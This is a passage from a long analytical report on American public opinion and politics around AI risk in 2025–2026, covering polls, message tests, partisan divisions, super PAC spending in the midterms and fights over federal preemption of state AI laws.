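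Internet searches suggest that news of a teenager's suicide may have drawn more public interest than years of prominent warnings about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose lead author, Philip Trippenbach, works for the Seismic Foundation, used searches as a rough measure of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The measure is rough because someone worried about AI may search for many other things.

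The July 2026 break-in should offer a cleaner test, because it was sudden and made an abstract danger concrete, but the polls taken around it are hard to compare. The Annenberg survey ended before the full extent of the incident was known, so it is a useful baseline, but the prominent polls of that autumn asked different questions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) drew on 5,154 adults surveyed between July 5 and August 1, so its sample mixes people who had heard the news with people who answered before it broke.

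Attitudes toward AI were probably worsening regardless of the break-in. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. In March, seven in ten people surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI would cut jobs. Negative attitudes in September are therefore weak evidence that the break-in turned people against AI.

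### What people say worries them

In October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is closer to the lab employees' position than to PauseAI's. Majorities also said AI was bad for society and opposed more data centers, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

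Fear of catastrophe is common when pollsters raise it. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. That fear doesn't fit neatly under either catastrophic or everyday risks, since it could include both voice-cloning fraud and terrorism with a biological weapon.

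People answer differently when a pollster doesn't mention the danger first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation also found people placed existential risk last among their possible concerns about AI. Concern was high but salience was low, meaning that a person can tell a pollster AI may threaten humanity and then go months without thinking about it.

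Sources disagree on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that it has held steady at about 60 percent across various polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Both rely at least partly on Seismic's research, so the gap probably comes from differently worded questions, and neither figure is strong evidence.

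When people describe their worries about AI in their own words, they talk about work. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* found job loss among the top concerns of Republicans, Democrats and independents. One woman called AI "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close" and predicted massive layoffs and greater wealth for the wealthy. Critics of risk talk describe this same fatalism, but the fear behind it here is economic. People can evidently feel that AI is unstoppable without anyone telling them about extinction.

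### Testing the messages

Trippenbach and co-authors went further than comparing polls. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They conclude that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They offer three psychological reasons:

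- People avoid reminders of death, and may dismiss a message that confronts them with it.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- They remember and respond to information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, because it also threatened everyone and did bring out huge crowds. The researchers respond that the audience of the 1983 television film *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima, and that many of them had seen bombed cities in person.

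These results deserve some caution. Reacting to a message takes much less commitment than joining a march, and the researchers were looking for a better campaign strategy, which gave them a reason to find that existing campaigns had failed. But they had no wish to play down the danger, since they accept that AI could cause human extinction and hope that worries about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce that risk.

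A small study suggests otherwise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who had known least about the subject changed their views the most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers shut out reminders of death. However, the participants had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already high before the event. The study also measured only their beliefs, not whether they later acted on them.

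The most informative test came about by luck. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The research firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

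In the first round, the researchers used a script that cited the fears of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in. They report that it had "a sizable persuasive effect" on people who had previously heard only conjecture. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and some compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Terminator*.

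But the test was not a controlled experiment, because the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds. They replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The groups were small, and the published summary gives no scores. The script also began with jobs, data centers and harm to children before it reached catastrophe, so the test cannot show how the break-in would have worked as an opening.

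Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centers. A politician who proposed these measures would not need to convince anyone that AI might end the world.

Participants' limited knowledge of the break-in may also help explain why extinction messages seem to fail. *We should have focused on AI risk communication*, another forum post, argues that hardly anyone explains AI risk to the general public, and that even OpenAI's report on the incident served regulators and business partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of advocates' spending supports this. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions, and safety groups only recently took an interest in social media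 creators. So the public may have ignored the warnings partly because few were meant for it. That would fit the critics' picture of a conversation among experts, though the public would have been left out because of the audience campaigners chose, not because of the idea of catastrophe itself.

### One movement or two

The two explanations overlap in practice. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centers, and later proposed to ban superintelligence. Casar, the bill's other sponsor, had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who stand with working people against an industry that would turn billionaires into trillionaires. The break-in gave both men a new and more urgent reason to confront companies they already opposed. The nurses' union that backed the October walkout similarly put its name beside an AI researcher's estimate of the odds of extinction.

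Schattschneider's theory would predict this sort of alliance, but the alliance also makes the second prediction hard to judge. The public did act, and the largest visible share of its activity concerned data centers and work, where people had something to lose and somewhere to object. Warnings of catastrophe moved far fewer people, but some of them ran AI companies or sat in Congress, and they made a halt to AI development something a legislature could vote for.

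## Whether AI safety has become a party issue

The critique's third prediction is that the parties will not divide over AI risk, because a common danger with a technical remedy gives them little to fight about. By the end of 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed most sharply about data centers, AI companies and President Trump's handling of AI, and were much closer on safety rules. This section covers voters, legislators and party leaders separately, because the two parties' voters can agree on an issue while their leaders fight about it.

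### State legislators before ChatGPT

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) provide a baseline from before the public dispute began. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators in the United States. Only 129 took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. They came from 44 states, but none were from California or Texas, and 65 percent were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. Those who responded were probably also more interested in AI policy than their colleagues, so the survey's percentages are rough.

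The two parties agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted looser government oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. The gap was just as wide on some uses of AI, such as policing, where 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

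The researchers then studied four AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

In 2019, Idaho passed a law on software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the original bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied that it was biased or called the problem theoretical. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

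In Illinois, bipartisan support depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race if they relied entirely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican colleague had defended it as a minimal burden.

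In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, the state considered a bill to restrict facial recognition in police departments and schools. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. Because it covered schools as well as the police, legislators did not treat it purely as a crime bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates place a new issue in the policy area friendliest to them.

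Four cases cannot show which trigger matters most. The Colorado bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and the kind of organization they regulated, so any of these could explain the Republican votes. The study also covers only measures that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict.

None of these laws dealt with catastrophic risks, but the cases suggest why AI safety might stay out of party politics. The parties were already arguing about racial bias, so a bill about racial bias in AI becomes part of that argument. The risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is newer, and neither party began with a fixed position on it.

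The cases also show what a bill's supporters can have to give up to reach agreement. Chaney won over the opponents in Idaho by dropping the demand for unbiased software, and SB 53 similarly met less resistance in California without the ban on releasing dangerous models. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a light rule to head off a stricter one and Democrats accept it as a first step. If so, a unanimous vote may mean that legislators have stopped discussing the options that would have divided them.

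### Congress in 2026

Republicans and Democrats in Congress were still close on safety four years later. Before the midterm elections, Newsweek rated every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on their votes and public statements. According to *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

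A party's average position can hide disagreement among its members. If half of them want to ban superintelligence and the other half want no rules at all, the average will look the same as that of a party of moderates. A member's general attitude to safety also doesn't show which bill that member would vote for.

News reports from September 2026 suggest that this second problem was serious. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described consensus on federal AI regulation as almost unimaginable that year. A day later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Ten days after that, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers under pressure to address AI's risks still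 largely disagreed about what to do.

Among the competing proposals, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had a sponsor from each party, and Klobuchar was negotiating hers with Cruz and Thune. The most drastic proposal, the superintelligence ban, came from Sanders and Casar, both on the left. This pattern fits the finding from the states that the parties have more trouble agreeing on stronger tools. But this is only a handful of bills, and Hawley has been harsher toward AI companies than many Democrats.

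### Voters on AI companies and on safety rules

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their opinions of AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened in the same direction.

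Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point in its first year in the poll. Earlier in 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. There was little sign in the ratings that his hostility had turned his supporters against the company or his opponents toward it.

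The Washington Times attributed the wider gaps to Trump's return to office and his support for the industry. This is plausible, since people often judge companies by their political allies, but two polls taken two years apart cannot rule out other causes. The newspaper also exaggerated when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favorable view of AI companies. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

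The parties' voters also differ over the economic effects of AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four co-authors. The researchers asked who would win and lose from AI, including whether it would help or replace workers and how it would affect prices. They grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers and found four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to prevent or delay job losses, such as bans on some automated systems, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs were associated with party preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

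| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators who saw AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern, 2021–22 | 76% | 70% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| State legislators who favored formal regulation, 2021–22 | 67% | 38% | Jacobson and colleagues |
| Adults who trusted the US to regulate AI well, 2025 | 36% | 54% | The Washington Times, from Pew |
| Adults who expected AI to hurt their job opportunities and wages, 2026 | 40% | 32% | The Washington Times, from Axios Harris |

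The 18-point gap on the Pew Research Center's question about trust may reflect what people thought of the government in 2025 rather than how much regulation they wanted. A Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration, for example, may want strict rules but doubt that the government will write them.

Republicans and Democrats agree much more when asked about the rules themselves. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support from both parties in July for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a mandatory, government-designed test of developers' systems. These proposals demand more than a general call for caution, and they involve the kind of government expertise that Republican state legislators resisted in 2021 and 2022.

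Support for AI guardrails is so high in some polls that it limits how far apart the parties can be. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that 91 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. If Republicans make up three in ten adults, about 70 percent of them would want guardrails even if everyone who didn't was a Republican. Engagious' small focus groups had suggested the same.

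There is little evidence that Republican voters oppose AI safety rules as such. The parties' voters disagree about who has benefited from AI and whom to trust with it. However, people who support "guardrails" may have different policies in mind, such as a ban on chatbots for children or a license for every large model, and a poll that mentioned a specific drawback of a policy might find a wider gap between the parties.

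### Whether the division is American

The survey by Borwein and co-authors suggests that beliefs about AI can follow party preferences in Canada as well as the United States. Evidence from other countries is mixed.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

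Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than putting innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. In the United States, people preferred safety to innovation and government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology did not significantly affect how strongly people supported regulation, and it did not shape which kind they wanted. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly.

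This is good evidence that support for AI rules is not simply a left-wing position. It is weaker evidence about parties, because an American can call herself conservative and still take her view of AI from a particular politician. The ideology results also combine all seven countries. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China and Germany, so the combined results could hide a real difference in one country.

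A German study found a larger role for politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a government telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 to build a statistical model of how people's answers depended on one another. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, measured by voting intention. It also depended on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The model allowed politics to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so it cannot show which came first.

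Political differences over AI therefore also exist outside the United States, at least among voters. The two studies asked different questions two and a half years apart, which may explain why only one found an effect. Neither covers the changes in American politics by 2026, when a president had made support for the AI industry part of his program and well-funded groups were spending on both sides.

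### Trump's statements and the Democratic response

In August 2026, Trump posted that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", according to Newsweek. Basu described the president's position in mid-September as "all gas, no brakes". On September 14, two days after the heads of four AI companies backed a slowdown, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

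Trump's tone then changed. On October 4 he announced an AI task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

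These statements leave Trump's policy unclear. He had moved from dismissing the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he had not accepted strong laws. State Republicans who preferred light oversight in 2021 held a similar view. His changes in position also make it harder for voters to learn a party line, because a loyal Republican who followed him closely would have heard three different messages in about ten weeks.

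Democratic leaders sounded more willing to legislate. After the midterms, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. She had also written an AI bill with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The same series published a Republican counterpart, Nathaniel Moran's *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Both titles imply that AI needs managing, though Moran's also calls it a race.

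### Divisions inside the parties

Disagreement within each party was at least as large as the gap between the two parties' averages. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, which Kate Gage heads, sorts American AI politics into six groups instead of two parties: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Tech Right wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws, and argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China.

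Republicans were divided between this group and populists who distrust large technology companies. Trump praised the industry, while Steve Bannon campaigned against superintelligence. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described the backlash against AI as creating unlikely allies across the country. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

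Democrats disagreed about how far to go. After the election, Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban, while Trahan asked for rules. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to several Democratic campaigns, said in Newsweek's webinar that some parts of the country wanted the economic development and that banning data centers was a bad idea. Irwin, Hashim and Ford predicted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the party would fracture because so many different types of Democrats had won.

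The third prediction is therefore partly right about the parties but wrong about the reason. Republicans and Democrats have not formed opposing sides on AI safety the way they did on climate change. But despite the shared danger, politicians disagreed about whether to ban systems, test them or leave companies alone, and these disagreements divided each party internally. By the four measures of politicization, division was high even though partisan polarization over safety was fairly low.

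Partly because of this arrangement, a Republican could still support a strict safety bill in 2026, or a Democrat oppose one, without leaving their party.

### The two networks and the race against Bores

The groups that spent the most on AI politics also tried to avoid choosing a party. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wanted light regulation and one national set of rules, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

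Much of the fight between the networks was between people who had made or hoped to make fortunes from rival AI companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

Supporters of stronger AI rules appear to have spent more than opponents. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, including $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the Tech Right. Stan cited another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both totals are well below the $140 million that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek.

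The largest contest was within a single party. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

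Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could say it had defeated one of the best-known legislators behind an AI safety law, and other legislators might have taken that as a warning. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose a candidate who opposed it. Public First's larger spending did not get its candidate elected. The result mostly shows that voters had other reasons to choose between two Democrats who agreed on much of the issue.

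Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for Congress in San Francisco, a city with many AI workers and investors. His victory shows that a politician could fight the largest AI companies in their home state and still win higher office. It does not prove that voters rewarded him for those bills, since he also had a long record on housing and other subjects.

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Another possible reason is that a safe seat is a good investment for a group that wants a reliable ally in the next Congress. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

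Leading the Future made its largest investment in a competitive general election in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used this support against her in the campaign, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won.

### What the campaign advertisements were about

Democratic candidates used AI mainly as an example of high costs and corruption. The advertisements against Graham presented her as caring more about promoting Trump's data center than reducing living expenses. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's campaign said Senator Jon Husted had given away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires for data centers. Brown defeated Husted, who had sponsored a failed bill to keep consumers from paying for the data centers' grid upgrades.

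Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that companies had received tax breaks while voters paid higher electric bills, and that this made people feel the industry had used the system to its own advantage.

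Jacobson and colleagues' framework helps explain why data centers divided the parties when safety did not. Democrats were already attacking Republicans over prices and favors for the rich, and data centers fit easily into those attacks. Trump's enthusiasm for building them strengthened the association. A candidate who warned about a model escaping human control would have had to explain an unfamiliar danger and then say why the other party was to blame for it.

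 No study has tested this explanation on the 2026 campaign, and candidates may simply have found that electric bills went down better with voters.

### Whether AI decided votes in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026. Voters also sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to Mills, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that covered data centers and other developments.

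The ballot measures are the clearest case of AI deciding how people voted, because they were about little else. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that passed these restrictions on data centers. But people who voted to keep a data center out of their town were not necessarily voting for safety tests on AI models.

AI's effect on the races for Congress is harder to judge, and the polls seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the same Newsweek webinar that AI ranked last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 percent. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centers a top issue. Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

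The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who has to name one main reason may choose the cost of living, but may also call data centers a major factor when asked about them separately. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) supports this explanation. In its exit polls, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

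In the CBS polls, most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, because party loyalty or other issues mattered more to them than the data center.

Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats.

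The election results cannot settle this. Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of publication were AI boosters. That would be notable if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats, but Newsweek did not make that comparison. The article also describes two of five defeated Republican senators as 60 percent, when two of five is 40 percent. Gage notes that all 11 candidates targeted by two populist groups lost, but the groups' influence cannot be judged without knowing how many of the 11 would have lost anyway.

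The results for Republicans backed by either network are more informative. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of them lost in the closest races, whether their backers wanted light regulation or strong safeguards. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, the Republicans Public First supported should have had some protection. The national swing against their party seems to have mattered more.

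Hashim's view is therefore the best supported for Congress, though AI could have affected the result indirectly by giving Democrats a vivid example of the costs and corruption they were campaigning against. Irwin and colleagues made this argument two days after Hashim's article. It would explain why many voters called data centers a factor but few named AI as their main reason.

An election can change AI policy even if voters were thinking about something else. Hashim expected a strong bill to pass in early 2027 that would require testing and government approval before the most advanced models are released. When he wrote, Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need as few as four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He also thought losing the election might make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, who would still have to sign the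 bill.

This forecast assumes that Democrats would agree among themselves, which Irwin and colleagues doubted, and that Republicans would not see a safety bill as a Democratic victory. Under the Secret Congress theory, the publicity that made AI a winning issue for Democrats could give Republicans a reason to vote against the bill. If a bill passed in 2027 with votes from both parties, that would be strong evidence that AI safety had not become a party issue, while a party-line vote would be the first clear sign that it had.

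## The fight over who decides: states, Congress, the White House or the companies

If Congress passed a strong AI safety law in 2027, it could override the ones that California and New York already had. Since 2025, state officials of both parties had been resisting efforts by Republican leaders in Congress and the White House to stop states from regulating AI. This fight is the best test of the critique's fourth prediction, that decisions about AI move away from elected bodies to agencies, experts and AI companies.

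### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, or judges can find a conflict that Congress did not mention. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state laws if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

The effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule. A moratorium forbids state rules without setting a federal one.

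A president can't do any of these things alone, because an executive order is only an instruction to the officials who work for the president. An order can direct government lawyers to sue a state, but the state's law stays in force until a judge blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state's legislature changes it. Presidents can also use federal grants to pressure states, but only within the limits of the statutes that created the grants.

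### The ten-year moratorium and the defense bill

House Republicans made the broadest attempt to stop states from regulating AI in May 2025, when they passed a moratorium as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to develop or use. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes.

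They failed because they disagreed among themselves. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, worked out a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had recently protected musicians against AI copies of their voices. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, arguing that Congress should not block state protections before it passed its own. On July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority once the deal collapsed, so the senators were less united than the count suggests.

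The moratorium was close to a pure case of depoliticization. It would have taken AI regulation away from state governments and left most decisions to companies, without requiring Congress to decide anything about AI itself.

Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year and few members want to vote against it, so it can carry a proposal that might not pass alone. Members of both parties objected again, and the final bill left preemption out.

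### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, a few days after congressional leaders gave up on the defense bill. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the United States as in a race with its adversaries for supremacy in AI. To win, Trump wrote, American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Since Congress had not overridden the state laws, he told officials to work against them by other means:

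- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, with no other job than challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no conflicting AI laws or that promised not to enforce them while the grant lasted.
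- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make a model alter "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Trump needed the bill because the order could not cancel state laws by itself. He also told the advisers to leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions made political sense because child safety and data centers were the issues that would most anger voters in 2026.

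The reasoning in the order matches the second step of the argument made by critics of AI-risk talk, in which a race leaves a country no choice. But Trump did not mention extinction or loss of control. He used the race to argue against regulation, and later called the fear of catastrophe a hoax. The order is therefore evidence that race language can help take decisions away from legislatures, but it doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe have the same effect.

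### Colorado's law in court

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado had passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination when businesses use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit or insurance. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. LawFuel reported that this was the first time the federal government had asked a court to strike down a state AI law.

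In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. The department could not argue that a federal AI law overrode Colorado's, because there was no such law.

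On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law, but no judge ruled on whether the challengers were right. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general had jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the parties expected legislators to replace the law before it took effect on June 30.

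The legislators did so within three weeks. The state house passed the replacement 57 to 6, the senate passed it 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Companies will then have to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the new law omits the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

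The dates suggest that Colorado revised its AI law mostly for its own reasons, not because of pressure from the White House. Polis had wanted to revise the law since signing it, and legislators had already tried twice. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor set up a working group in October 2025, two months before Trump's order. The group published its proposal in mid-March, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word. xAI did not sue until April, so the lawsuit can't have produced most of the changes, though it may have hurried the legislators. Trump's order may have influenced the working group.

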